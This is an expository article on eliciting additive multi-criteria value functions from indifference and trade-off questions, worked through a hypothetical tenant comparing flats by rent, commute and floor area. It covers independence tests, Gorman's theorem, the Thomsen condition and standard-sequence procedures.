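# Eliciting additive value functions from indifference answers: trade-off methods and how many questions they take

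## What an additive value function is and what one indifference answer tells

An additive value function scores options that differ in several respects. It gives an option one number for each respect, adds the numbers, and ranks the options by their totals. Decision analysts use such functions to help people and organisations choose between cars, office sites or military space systems, and economists and psychologists study them as a way of measuring preferences. The numbers are hard to find because few people could say what a commute shorter by twenty minutes is worth to them on a scale from 0 to 100. But many can say how much extra rent would exactly offset the shorter commute, and such answers are enough to recover the whole function if the preferences behind them are orderly in certain ways.

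The person whose preferences are in question is the decision maker; the analyst asks the questions. The respects in which options differ are criteria (many books say "attributes"), and every option has a level on each criterion. Given two options, the decision maker either prefers one of them or is indifferent, which means that she finds them exactly equally good. Write xᵢ for the level of option x on criterion i. The additive model then has the form

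v(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

and the decision maker prefers x to y exactly when v(x) is larger than v(y). Equal totals mean indifference. Each vᵢ is a marginal value function, the part of the sum that belongs to one criterion.

A decision maker's preferences fit this form only if she can compare any two options and her comparisons are transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Her criteria must also meet independence conditions, which roughly require that her preferences over some criteria do not depend on the levels of the others.

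### The flats

An invented example makes the model concrete. A tenant compares flats on monthly rent, commuting time and floor area, and her marginal value functions take these values:

| Criterion | Worst level | Middle level | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent (euros a month) | 2,000 = 0 | 1,600 = 32 | 1,000 = 50 |
| Commute (minutes) | 60 = 0 | 40 = 20 | 20 = 30 |
| Floor area (square metres) | 40 = 0 | 60 = 12 | 80 = 20 |

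Value changes linearly between neighbouring levels in the table. The levels where the slope may change are called break points, and the range between two neighbouring break points is an interval. Each euro saved is worth 0.08 points on the interval from 2,000 to 1,600 euros, and 0.03 points below 1,600. Each of the first twenty minutes cut from the commute is worth 1 point, and each of the next twenty is worth half a point. Each extra square metre of floor area is worth 0.6 points up to 60 square metres, and 0.4 points above that.

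A flat of 60 square metres, 40 minutes from work, for 1,600 euros scores 32 + 20 + 12 = 64. A flat of 80 square metres, 60 minutes from work, for 1,300 euros scores 41 + 0 + 20 = 61, so the tenant narrowly prefers the first. The best possible flat scores 100 and the worst 0.

The analyst doesn't know these values and has to recover them. Suppose for now that he knows where the break points lie. That leaves six unknown slopes, two for each criterion.

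### Free starting points, one common unit

Suppose a second analyst draws up a table for the same tenant with every rent value 500 points higher and every commuting value 7 points lower. Every total rises by 493 points, so the flats that scored 64 and 61 now score 557 and 554. Because the differences between totals are unchanged, we could not tell from any choice the tenant makes which table is right. Multiplying every entry by ten would also leave the ranking of the flats unchanged.

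Doubling only the commuting values changes the preferences that the table represents. In the original table, a flat with a rent of 2,000 and a 40-minute commute gets 20 points, and so does one with a rent of 1,750 and a 60-minute commute. If their floor area is the same, the tenant is indifferent between them. With the doubled values, the first flat gets 40 points and the second still gets 20, which would mean that she prefers the first, although she is indifferent.

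Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (the letters stand for multiple criteria decision making), state the general result. If two sets of marginal value functions represent the same preferences, one set turns into the other by

v′ᵢ = k·vᵢ + bᵢ

where k is a single positive number for all criteria and each criterion may have its own bᵢ. The result needs levels fine enough that a change on one criterion can find an exact match on another, as rents and minutes do.

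Building the table shows why there is no more freedom than this. We can give the worst level of each criterion 0 points and the step from 60 to 40 minutes 20 points. Both choices are arbitrary, but once we make them, a rent of 1,750 must get 20 points, because 1,750 at 60 minutes is as good as 2,000 at 40. Further indifferences settle further levels in the same way. Bouyssou and Pirlot suggest the analogy of two calendars, which can start from different years and still give the same number of days between two events.

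A flat scoring 64 is therefore not "twice as good" as one scoring 32, because the zero is a convention. Adding the scores is also partly a convention. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that taking the exponential of every total turns the sum into a product, which ranks the options the same way. Equal differences in points do have meaning, in that a gain of 20 points on commuting offsets a loss of 20 points on rent.

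### What a weight measures

Practitioners often write the model with separate weights. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) scales each marginal function from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best and multiplies it by a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The table for the flats can be rewritten in this form, with weights of 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for commuting and 0.2 for floor area.

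The 0.5 means that going from 2,000 to 1,000 euros accounts for half of the difference in value between the worst flat and the best. It does not mean that rent is the most important criterion in general, because weights depend on the ranges, and without stated ranges there is no definite answer to which criterion matters more. Suppose the search narrows to flats between 1,800 and 2,000 euros, with the other ranges as before. The rent range is now worth 16 points out of a possible 66, and the weights become roughly 0.24 for rent, 0.45 for commuting and 0.30 for floor area. Rent has dropped from the heaviest criterion to the lightest, although the tenant's preferences have not changed.

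Bouyssou and Pirlot write that trying to get weights by asking whether one criterion is "more important" than another "makes no sense." Under British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, appraisers instead consider how much the difference between the best and worst choices on each criterion matters, a practice known as swing weighting. People readily answer the importance question, but their answers can produce the wrong weights. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* describes two experiments on whether weights grow with the range of a criterion, as the model requires. Weights from direct judgments of importance did not, so they were not the weights that an additive value function needs.

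### One matching question, worked through

A trade-off is the amount of one criterion that exactly makes up for a given change on another. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines it similarly. An analyst finds trade-offs by asking matching questions. In the usual form, described in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026), two options differ on only two criteria. The analyst states three of the four levels on those criteria, and the decision maker fills in the fourth so that the options are equally good.

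The tenant might be asked to compare two flats with the same floor area. The first rents for 2,000 euros and is 40 minutes from work, and the second is 60 minutes from work. At what rent would the second be exactly as good as the first?

She says 1,750. Under the additive model, and with 60 square metres in both flats, her answer means

v_rent(2,000) + v_commute(40) + v_area(60) = v_rent(1,750) + v_commute(60) + v_area(60).

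The floor-area terms cancel, whatever they are. This is why the analyst can leave the common level vague, and it is also the place where the independence conditions earn their keep. Rearranging leaves

v_commute(40) − v_commute(60) = v_rent(1,750) − v_rent(2,000).

So the twenty minutes between 60 and 40 and the 250 euros between 2,000 and 1,750 are worth the same. Each change stays inside a single interval, where value per unit is constant. Let c₁ be the value of a minute saved between 60 and 40 minutes, and r₁ the value of a euro saved between 2,000 and 1,600. The answer becomes one linear equation in two unknown slopes:

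20·c₁ = 250·r₁, or c₁ = 12.5·r₁.

So a minute is worth 12.50 euros of monthly rent on these two intervals. The analyst still does not know that c₁ is 1 and r₁ is 0.08, because slopes of 100 and 8 would fit the answer equally well. Choosing between the two pairs only sets the unit of value. He also has not learned anything about rents below 1,600 euros, commutes under 40 minutes, or floor area.

The exchange rate also holds only where he asked. Let the first flat cost 1,700 euros instead of 2,000 and put the same question again. The tenant now needs the distant flat to cost 1,200, so the same twenty minutes have become worth 500 euros. The drop from 1,700 to 1,200 crosses the break point at 1,600, and the equation picks up a third unknown, r₂, the value of a euro saved below 1,600:

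20·c₁ = 100·r₁ + 400·r₂.

Combining this with the first equation gives r₂ = 0.375·r₁, which agrees with the table (r₂ = 0.03, r₁ = 0.08). An analyst who did not know the break points could still write each answer as an equality between differences in value, but could not yet express those differences in terms of slopes.

Some matching questions have no answer. If the nearer flat costs 1,000 euros, the distant one would have to cost less to be equally attractive, but 1,000 is the lowest price in the range. Auriau and colleagues let the respondent answer "None" when the second criterion cannot make up the difference.

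### Choosing and rating instead

Asking the tenant to choose between two options gives an inequality, whereas a match gives an equation. Offered 2,000 euros with 40 minutes or 1,800 euros with 60, she takes the first, which scores 20 points against 16, so c₁ is more than 10·r₁. Offered 2,000 euros with 40 minutes or 1,700 euros with 60, she takes the second, so c₁ is less than 15·r₁. An analyst who keeps halving the gap will approach the exact ratio of c₁ to r₁, 12.50, but slowly, because narrowing a rent from a range of 1,000 euros to less than one euro takes ten choices.

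If each criterion has only a few fixed grades, even a complete set of choices may not determine the values. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example with three grades on one criterion and two on the other, and a full ranking of the six resulting options. On a scale where the top grade of the first criterion is worth 3 and the bottom grade 0, the middle grade can be worth 1 or 2 without changing the ranking.

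A match carries more information than a choice if the decision maker can really produce it, but choices are more familiar. People choose between flats in ordinary life, while hardly anyone names the rent that would make two flats equally attractive to them. Bouyssou and Pirlot also regard judgments of indifference as less firmly established than judgments of preference.

Rating looks easier than either. The analyst calls a 60-minute commute 0 and a 20-minute commute 100, and asks the tenant to place 40 minutes in between. (To agree with her table, she would have to say 67.) The flaw in this question is that it involves no second criterion. Her rating expresses how strongly she feels about one improvement compared with another, and inferring what she would give up for either takes further assumptions. Some theorists doubt that such comparisons mean anything. Smith and Dyer cite the economist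 Mark Machina, who wrote that he would respond to such a question by asking what it meant.

In their worked example, the halfway point a person states directly differs from the one found by trade-offs. The person values a life by its quality, multiplied by the square root of its length in years and by a term for consumption. Quality runs from 0.2 to 1, and if asked for the halfway point, this person would naturally say 0.6. But with consumption held fixed, the person is indifferent between 50 years at quality 0.2 and 10 years at about 0.447, and also between 50 years at 0.447 and 10 years at 1. Both rises in quality offset the same loss of 40 years, so the additive model needs 0.447 as the halfway point. The person's preferences do have an additive form, but it is a sum of logarithms, and an analyst who adds up the direct ratings instead can rank options wrongly.

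People have used ratings anyway. Smith and Dyer discuss a value function with 134 criteria that analysts built to compare 43 systems concepts for the US Air Force. The project teams simply agreed on the shape of each marginal function. This may have worked well enough, but it rested on an assumption about strength of preference that the analysts never mentioned.

### Measuring with a borrowed rod

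Matching closely resembles measuring length. Placing two rods side by side shows which is longer, but this gives only an order. To get numbers that can meaningfully be added, we choose one rod as the standard, lay copies of it end to end alongside the rod being measured, and count them. A rod longer than seven copies but shorter than eight has a length between 7 and 8, and a smaller standard narrows the range.

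Preferences cannot be measured by combining goods in the way that lengths are measured by laying objects end to end. In an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, someone may prefer three pairs of trousers to three jackets but prefer three of each to six pairs of trousers. If the value of a collection were the sum of the values of its goods, adding three pairs of trousers to both sides of the first comparison could never reverse the preference.

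The physicist Norman Campbell concluded from this sort of difficulty that psychologists were not measuring anything. As Luce and Suppes recount in *Representational Measurement Theory*, he held that measurement has to start from an operation like the joining of rods, and that psychology has none of its own. The solution was to use an interval on another criterion as the rod. *The Ongoing Dialog between Empirical Science and Measurement Theory* (Luce, 1996) describes an interval on one component as "matched" by an interval on the other, and shows how such matches can take the place of joining. For the tenant, the interval from 60 to 40 minutes matches the rent interval from 2,000 to 1,750. Finding the next rent interval, starting at 1,750, that matches the same twenty minutes begins a standard sequence, a series of levels equally spaced in value.

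Two proofs that this works appeared within a few years of each other. The economist Gérard Debreu (1983), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, first published in 1960, reduced the problem to the geometric question of when three families of curves in a plane can be straightened into three families of parallel lines. With two criteria as the axes, the three families are the vertical lines, the horizontal lines and the indifference curves, which join options that are equally good. If some respacing of the axes makes the indifference curves straight and parallel, an additive value function exists. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently reached a similar result by algebra in 1964. Luce and Suppes judge that these two versions, more than anything else, persuaded psychologists that measurement did not need an operation like joining rods. The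 first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by David Krantz, Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky, became the standard reference for the theory.

Decision analysts had begun to borrow it by then. Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling Preferences*, credit Howard Raiffa, in 1969, and Ward Edwards, in 1971. In 1976 Ralph Keeney and Raiffa published *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, which set out how a confused decision maker can systematically examine her own feelings to arrive at the trade-offs she needs. Smith and Dyer reduce the procedure to three steps: confirm that the criteria are independent in the required sense, find the marginal value functions, then find the weights. For the flats, the first step includes checking that the tenant would still name 1,750 euros if both flats had 40 square metres, or if both had 80.

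## Testing whether criteria can be judged separately

If the tenant would name a rent other than 1,750 euros when both flats are 40 square metres, or when both are 80, then the rate of 12.50 euros a minute holds only for medium-sized flats. The analyst would still not know the rate for smaller or larger ones.

Judging criteria separately requires preferential independence. A set of criteria is preferentially independent of the others if the decision maker's preferences among options that differ only on that set stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the other criteria. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, describe it as the absence of any "synergy effect" between criteria. The idea is older than decision analysis. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* traces it in consumer theory to the economists Sono, in 1943, and Leontief, in 1947.

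Preferences are weakly independent when each single criterion has this property. They are mutually independent when every set of criteria has it, except the empty set and the full set. An additive value function requires mutual independence, because any levels two options share add the same number of points to both totals.

The usual example of a failure is a diner who prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Even weak independence fails here, because the diner's preference between the wines depends on the dish. An additive function would have to give red more points than white to match the preference with beef, and fewer to match the preference with fish.

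Such a crude failure is unlikely with the flats, since a lower rent is better whatever the commute and the floor area. But the trade-off between two criteria may still depend on the level of a third. Bouyssou, in *Decisions with multiple attributes*, compares two jobs. The first lets you spend 75% of nights at home, in a city that scores 10 for attractiveness. The second lets you spend every night at home, but the city scores only 2. Someone could reasonably prefer the first job if neither brings a rise in salary, and the second if both bring a rise of 40. This person always wants more nights at home, a nicer city and more money, so weak independence holds. But their choice between the jobs depends on a salary rise that is the same for both, and no additive function allows that.

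### Asking the same question in a larger flat

To test whether the tenant's trade-off depends on floor area, the analyst repeats the matching question that gave 1,750 euros, first with 40 square metres in both flats and some time later with 80. Asking the full question again is better than asking "would that change in a bigger flat?", which encourages the tenant to say no out of politeness.

If her preferences are those in the table, she says 1,750 both times. Suppose that she says 1,850 for the larger flats. The same twenty minutes are then worth 250 euros in a small flat and 150 in a large one, and the analyst has two equations,

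20·c₁ = 250·r₁ and 20·c₁ = 150·r₁,

which no positive slopes can satisfy together. Rent and commuting time are not preferentially independent of floor area.

Independence is a claim about every floor area and every combination of rent and commute, so matching answers can't prove it, but one clear failure would refute it. He can start with the smallest and largest floor areas, because a dependence that grows steadily with size will be greatest between them. Adding a middle size helps catch a dependence that appears only at intermediate sizes. He could also repeat the test with a second trade-off, such as the one that started from 1,700 euros and led her to name 1,200, in case the dependence appears only among cheaper flats. Three sizes and two trade-offs require six answers for this pair of criteria, which seems reasonable for an important decision.

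With more than three criteria, the analyst can move all the criteria outside the trade-off from worst to best at once. This saves questions, but two dependences with opposite effects could cancel out, so he should separately move any criterion he suspects. He also needs some idea of how consistent the decision maker's answers are, because a shift from 1,750 to 1,740 means little if her answer would change that much when asked the same question twice.

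*Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes such checks at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering consultancies. The group wanted to quantify its objectives and had drawn up twelve criteria, including retained earnings, base pay and formal training. Keeney and Keshavan Nair, a vice-president at one of the firms, examined whether pairs of criteria were preferentially independent of the others, at first using Nair's preferences. Independence seemed a fair assumption in all but three cases.

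### Repairing a failure

One of the three failures involved the firm's ability to attract investment from its shareholders. The planning committee decided that this criterion was redundant and dropped it, because retained earnings already captured how desirable it was to invest in the firm, and base and incentive pay captured whether staff could afford to.

Keeney (1981), in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies Among Objectives*, gives a method for handling dependence between criteria. The analyst first finds out why the dependence exists, then either divides the criteria into components or transforms them into a new set with less dependence between them.

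Suppose the tenant who answered 1,850 explains that a flat of 80 square metres would have room for a desk, so she would work at home two days a week and travel on three days instead of five. In a small flat, living twenty minutes closer to work saves her 100 minutes a week on the way there, and she would pay 250 euros for that. In a large flat it saves 60 minutes, for which she would pay 150. Either way, she would pay 2.50 euros for each minute saved per week. If the analyst redefines the criterion as minutes of travel a week, and she values those minutes at a constant rate, the size of the flat no longer affects what she would give up to travel less, although it still affects how much she travels.

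Splitting a criterion helps when it stands for two things. A tenant may take a low rent as a sign of a noisy street, and infer more noise for a large flat than for a small one, so her answers about rent are partly about noise. If the analyst makes noise a separate criterion and states its level in every question, her answers about rent can reflect money alone. But splitting can also create problems. At Woodward-Clyde, replacing base pay with three criteria, one for each of three grades of staff, seemed attractive at first, but Keeney lists this among the three cases where independence failed. This may be because the value of a rise for junior staff depends on what senior staff are getting.

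Merging the criteria is the most dependable repair and the least informative. The diner's wine and main course become a single criterion, the meal, with beef and red wine as one of its levels. Interactions between wine and food no longer violate the model's assumptions, because the model no longer treats them separately. However, the diner has to evaluate every combination, which means a hundred levels if the two original criteria had ten each.

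Analysts sometimes leave out a criterion that can't be judged separately from the others. Keeney (1976), in *A Utility Function for Examining Policy Affecting Salmon in the Skeena River*, modelled the interests of fishermen in British Columbia by interviewing Ray Hilborn, a researcher who answered as he expected the fishermen to. An early list of criteria included freedom, measured by the number of boats fishing an area. But the income fishermen would give up to avoid crowded waters depended on how many days a year they fished. The final list has their income, the days they fish and the number of salmon species, with no separate criterion for crowding. This makes the model simpler. However, if fishermen mind crowds for reasons that the other criteria miss, the model will misjudge any policy that puts more boats on the water.

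An analyst may also accept a small failure of independence. In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, a survey of models for choices under risk, Keeney (1975) suggests that assuming independence may be a good approximation even where it does not hold exactly, or that the analyst can fit separate functions to different ranges of the criteria. For the flats, this could mean one table for those big enough to work in and another for the rest.

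### Does a failure only show badly chosen criteria?

Bouyssou and colleagues report that many authors, among them Keeney, Bernard Roy, and Detlof von Winterfeldt with Ward Edwards, blame failures of independence almost entirely on poorly structured criteria. On this view, the answer of 1,850 reveals a fault in the analyst's list of criteria. Similarly, if someone prefers pizza to steak but would rather not eat pizza two days running, the analyst has left out variety as a criterion.

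The repairs above support this view. In each case the dependence had a reason, and finding it improved the description of what the person cared about. But if any merging of criteria counts as a repair, the view is true by definition, because an analyst can always merge criteria until only one is left and there is nothing to add up. The existence of some repair therefore proves very little. A useful repair must leave several criteria, each simple enough to ask about, and nobody has shown that one always exists.

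Some sensible preferences seem not to allow criteria to be judged separately. Bouyssou and colleagues describe schedules scored from 0 to 1 on how well they satisfy each of several constraints, where planners commonly rate a schedule by its lowest score. If schedules A and B both score 0.6 on the first constraint, and A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.7 on the second, their lowest scores are 0.5 and 0.6, so the planner prefers B. If both instead score 0.3 on the first constraint, they have the same lowest score and the planner rates them equally. The preference changes because the planner cares about how the scores combine, in a way a sum cannot express, and not because the planner has overlooked a criterion.

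How much this matters depends on the setting. Bouyssou contrasts decision aiding, where an analyst can spend time with the decision maker and rework the criteria, with recommendation systems, which have to use the attributes they are given and have little access to the user. Advice to restructure the criteria is therefore good for decision aiding but little help for recommendation systems. Even so, Bouyssou thinks it nearly hopeless to work without at least weak independence, or something close to it.

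### Two checks in place of six

With three criteria, there are six sets to check: rent, commute and area on their own, and the three pairs. In general, n criteria give 2ⁿ − 2 sets, so Woodward-Clyde's twelve criteria gave 4,094. The economist W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 that most of these checks are unnecessary.

His theorem, which Keeney (1976) restates in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, is about overlapping sets, meaning two sets that share at least one criterion although neither contains the other. If each of them is preferentially independent of the criteria outside it, then so are

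- the criteria in either set,
- the criteria in both,
- the criteria in the first but not the second, and those in the second but not the first,
- the criteria in exactly one of the two.

For the flats, suppose that {rent, commute} passes when the analyst varies floor area, and {rent, area} passes when he varies the commute. Rent then passes on its own because both pairs contain it. Commute and area each pass on their own because they are what remains when rent is removed from each pair. {commute, area} also passes because it contains the criteria that appear in exactly one of the pairs, so the two checks settle all six sets.

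The last of these results is the surprising one, since the analyst never varied the rent. We can follow how it comes about. Write a flat as (rent, minutes, square metres). According to the tenant's table,

(2,000, 32, 60) ~ (2,000, 44, 80),

where ~ means that she is indifferent. At a rent of 2,000, twenty square metres make up for twelve minutes. Must they also do so at 1,900?

She is also indifferent between (2,000, 44, 80) and (1,900, 44, 60), so twenty square metres make up for 100 euros. Her trade-offs between rent and area do not depend on the commute, so this holds at 32 minutes too:

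(2,000, 32, 80) ~ (1,900, 32, 60).

Putting the first two indifferences together gives (2,000, 32, 60) ~ (1,900, 44, 60). Her trade-offs between rent and commute do not depend on area, so we may replace 60 by 80 on both sides:

(2,000, 32, 80) ~ (1,900, 44, 80).

Both lines now have the same flat on the left, so she must be indifferent between the two flats on the right, (1,900, 32, 60) and (1,900, 44, 80). This is the original trade-off at the new rent. Gorman's general proof covers the further steps needed for other rents.

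With n criteria, checking n − 1 pairs is enough if the pairs link all the criteria together. The simplest choice is to pair one criterion with each of the others. Any two of these pairs overlap, so the theorem implies that every single criterion and every other pair can also be judged separately from the rest, and joining overlapping pairs extends this to larger sets. Woodward-Clyde would have needed eleven pairs. Rent or cost is a natural choice for the shared criterion, because people are used to trading money against other things. If the pairs don't link all the criteria, they are not enough. With four criteria, for example, checking {1, 2} and {3, 4} establishes nothing about {1, 3}.

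Keeney extends the result to utility independence, the corresponding condition for preferences over gambles. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which Gorman's theorem fails because the sets are only "nonstrictly" separable. Roughly, this means that changing the other criteria may turn a preference into a tie but never reverses it, as happened with the schedules. An analyst who checks only for reversals therefore cannot rely on the shortcut.

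### When an additive function must exist

The additive model implies independence, and with three or more criteria the converse nearly holds. Bouyssou and Pirlot's statement of the theorem assumes that restricted solvability holds on every criterion and that at least three criteria are essential. An additive value function then exists exactly when the preferences are a weak order, are mutually independent and satisfy the Archimedean condition.

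A weak order is a complete and transitive ranking that allows ties. A criterion is essential if at least one change on it matters to the decision maker. If the tenant did not care about floor area at all, only two of her criteria would be essential, and this theorem would not apply.

Restricted solvability requires that if a distant flat is worse than a nearby one when it rents for 2,000 euros and better when it rents for 1,600, some rent in between makes the two equally good. For the tenant, that rent is 1,750 euros. The condition would fail if rents could only be set in steps of 100 euros. It is "restricted" because it requires a match only when one level makes the option worse than the alternative and another makes it better. Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate why the condition should not require more with a firm that compares an ordinary software investment with a move into the cocaine market.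 There may be no profit that would make the second as good as the first, and restricted solvability does not require one.

The Archimedean condition requires any sequence of equally valued steps between two fixed levels to end, so that enough small improvements always add up to a large one. This rules out levels that are infinitely good or bad. For example, the rent range can be divided into steps that are each worth one point, the value of one minute saved between 60 and 40 minutes. There are 32 steps of 12.50 euros from 2,000 down to 1,600 and another 18 of about 33 euros from there to 1,000, so 50 steps cover the range. No interview could show that a sequence never ends, so in practice the analyst assumes the condition holds.

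Of these conditions, the analyst can usefully question the decision maker only about independence and transitivity. Solvability depends mostly on how finely the levels are graded, which he can see by looking at the criteria. The theorem also assumes that she can rank every combination of levels, including ones she will never be offered, such as a flat of 80 square metres, 20 minutes from work, for 1,000 euros. Abdellaoui and Gonzales count this assumption among the drawbacks of a function that splits into parts.

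### Why two criteria need one more condition

With only rent and commute, the sets to check are rent alone and commute alone, so mutual independence is the same as weak independence. It requires only that she prefer lower rents at any commute and shorter commutes at any rent. This is too weak to guarantee an additive function, so we must also require the Thomsen condition, under which two indifferences imply a third.

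Suppose the tenant gives these two answers, with floor area left out:

(2,000, 32 min) ~ (1,900, 44 min)

(1,900, 20 min) ~ (1,825, 32 min)

Under an additive model, we can add the two equations. A rent of 1,900 then appears once on each side, and so does a commute of 32 minutes. Cancelling them leaves

(2,000, 20 min) ~ (1,825, 44 min).

The scores in the table are consistent with this, since the two flats score 24 points each in the first pair, 38 each in the second and 30 each in the conclusion.

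If she had said 1,800 instead of 1,825 in the last comparison, her answers would still fit a preference for low rents and short commutes, and independence would hold, but no additive function could represent them. In Debreu's geometry, the Thomsen condition ensures that a single respacing of the axes can straighten all the indifference curves.

Bring floor area back, and 1,800 is no longer open to her. We saw that the first answer, together with the match between 100 euros and twenty square metres, makes (32 min, 60 m²) as good as (44 min, 80 m²) at any rent. This gives a chain:

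(2,000, 20, 80) ~ (1,900, 20, 60) ~ (1,825, 32, 60) ~ (1,825, 44, 80).

The first link exchanges twenty square metres for 100 euros, the second is her second answer, and the third exchanges twenty square metres for twelve minutes. The flats at the two ends have the same area, so independence lets us ignore area, and the remaining indifference is the conclusion of the Thomsen condition. The third criterion lets us derive this condition from mutual independence, whereas with only two criteria we would have to assume it separately.

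The chain relied on a floor area that exactly matched 100 euros. Gonzales, in *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components*, proves that the Thomsen condition follows from independence because the third criterion is solvable, and that merely having a third criterion is not enough. The proof constructs preferences over two continuous criteria and a third with only two levels, in which independence holds and the Thomsen condition fails. So if the tenant's third criterion were "balcony or no balcony", the analyst would still have to check the Thomsen condition for rent and commute. The check takes three matching questions, and the predicted answer to the last is 1,825.

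### When every criterion has only a few grades

If all the criteria are like the balcony, exact matches become rare and the theorems above no longer apply. Independence then falls well short of what is needed, even for a small set of options. Bouyssou and Pirlot show this with two criteria of three grades each, a, b, c and d, e, f. The table gives the rank of each of the nine combinations, with 1 as the best:

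| | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| b | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| c | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks get worse along every row and down every column. Independence therefore holds, because a is always better than b and b is always better than c, whatever the other grade, and likewise for d, e and f. The Thomsen condition cannot fail, because it applies only when there are ties, and there are none here.

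Yet no additive function fits. Read three comparisons from the table:

- af (rank 4) is better than cd (rank 6)
- ce (rank 7) is better than bf (rank 8)
- bd (rank 2) is better than ae (rank 3)

The options on the left use each of the six grades exactly once, and so do the options on the right. Any additive function must therefore give the two sides the same total. But each option on the left has to score more than its partner on the right, which would make the left total larger, so no additive function can meet both requirements.

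The cancellation conditions exclude this kind of clash. They apply to any m options on the left, each paired with one of m options on the right, such that on every criterion the same grades appear equally often on both sides. If each of the first m − 1 options on the left is at least as good as its partner, then the last one must not be better than its partner. The condition implies independence when m = 2 and transitivity when m = 3, but the example shows that the condition for m = 3 is stronger than independence and transitivity combined. For a finite set of options, an additive value function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and satisfy the condition for every m.

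No fixed number of these conditions is enough for all finite sets. For each m, some preferences on a finite set meet the condition for m but violate it for m + 1. For a set of a given size, finitely many conditions are enough, but working out how many is a hard combinatorial problem.

Instead of working through the list, the analyst can use linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Each preference gives a linear inequality between the unknown values, each indifference gives a linear equation, and the method tests whether any values satisfy them all. The nine options above give eight inequalities, one for each pair of neighbours in the ranking, and no values satisfy all eight. The analyst could then ask the decision maker to reconsider one of the clashing comparisons. If she ranked ae above bd, swapping second and third place, the whole ranking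 would become additive, with values of 15 for a, 4 for b, 12 for d, 10 for e, and 0 for c and f.

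## Finding the shape of the value function on each criterion

Suppose the tenant's preferences pass the tests of independence, so that an additive value function exists. The analyst then needs the marginal value function for each criterion. For commuting, he needs to know how value rises as the commute falls from 60 minutes to 20. He can mark off equal steps of value along the criterion, or split its range into halves of equal value and then into quarters. If he already knows the break points, he can find the slope of the function on each interval between them.

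### Equal steps along one criterion

For a standard sequence on commuting time, the analyst picks two rents and uses them in every question. Take 2,000 and 1,900 euros, with the same floor area throughout. One flat costs 1,900 and is 60 minutes from work. How close would a flat for 2,000 have to be to be exactly as good? The tenant says 52 minutes. He then moves the cheaper flat to 52 minutes and repeats the question, and she says 44. From 44 she goes to 32:

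(1,900, 60 min) ~ (2,000, 52 min)

(1,900, 52 min) ~ (2,000, 44 min)

(1,900, 44 min) ~ (2,000, 32 min)

Each line sets a difference in commuting value equal to the same difference in rent value, so the three commuting steps are worth the same. In the table for the flats, a fall in rent from 2,000 to 1,900 is worth 8 points, so commutes of 60, 52, 44 and 32 minutes are worth 0, 8, 16 and 24 points. The next question has no answer, because going from 32 minutes to 20 adds only 6 points.

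The steps are 8, 8 and 12 minutes long, so a minute saved is worth less on short commutes. The analyst does not need to know how value changes between rents of 2,000 and 1,900 euros, because the questions use only those two rents.

He has to guess the values between the levels he has found, and the usual guess is a straight line. Forty minutes is a third of the way from 44 to 32, so he gives it 16 + 8/3, or about 18.7 points, when the correct figure is 20. An error of 1.3 points is equivalent to about 17 euros of rent when the rent is above 1,600 euros, and about 44 euros when it is below. Any error from the straight line is an underestimate here, because each further minute saved is worth no more than the last.

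To value a 20-minute commute, he can ask her what rent would make a flat 32 minutes away as good as one 20 minutes away at 2,000 euros. She says 1,925. If every euro between 1,900 and 2,000 is worth the same, the 75-euro difference means that going from 32 to 20 minutes is worth three quarters of a step, or 6 points.

### Two criteria in lock step

Rent also needs a marginal value function, and the interval from 60 to 52 minutes can be used as the unit for measuring it. Keeney and Raiffa build both sequences at once, which they call the lock-step procedure.

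It starts with the same first answer, 52 minutes. The analyst then takes the flat with both improvements, at 1,900 euros and 52 minutes. He asks what commute would make a flat for 2,000 euros equally good (44 minutes), and what rent would make a flat 60 minutes away equally good (1,800 euros). Each criterion now has two steps.

Before going on, he compares 1,900 euros at 44 minutes with 1,800 euros at 52. Both flats are three steps better than the starting point, so the tenant should be indifferent between them. Her earlier answers guarantee this only if the Thomsen condition holds, and Bouyssou and Pirlot put a question mark on the same comparison in their drawing of the grid.

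If she is indifferent, the analyst finds the third level on each criterion, 32 minutes and 1,700 euros. He then reaches the end of the commuting range and continues with rent alone, finding levels at 1,600, about 1,333 and about 1,067 euros. The rent steps grow from 100 euros to about 267 at 1,600 euros, the break point in the table. Because the two sequences share a unit of value, the analyst learns how commuting values compare with rent values as well as the shape of each value function.

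### How one bad answer travels

Suppose the tenant's first answer is 50 minutes instead of 52, and all her later answers agree with the table. Starting from 50, her next answers for the same 100 euros are 42 and then 28 minutes. The analyst records 60, 50, 42 and 28 minutes as 0, 8, 16 and 24 points, but their true values are 0, 10, 18 and 26. Every recorded value after the first is 2 points too low, and nothing in the later answers looks odd. Bouyssou and Pirlot count this among the drawbacks of the method.

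The error grows if he then uses the faulty interval to measure rent. He thinks the interval from 60 to 50 minutes is worth 8 points, but it is worth 10. His rent sequence becomes 2,000, 1,900, 1,775, 1,650, 1,400 and 1,067. He gives the last of these 40 points when it is worth 48. The error on commuting stayed at 2 points, but on rent each new step adds another 2.

The comparison in the lock-step procedure can reveal this. A flat for 1,775 euros at 50 minutes scores 28 and one for 1,900 euros at 42 minutes scores 26, so the tenant should prefer the first. But the difference is worth only 25 euros, and she may well call them equal. If she does prefer the first, the cause might also be a failure of independence, so the analyst should repeat the first question before drawing conclusions.

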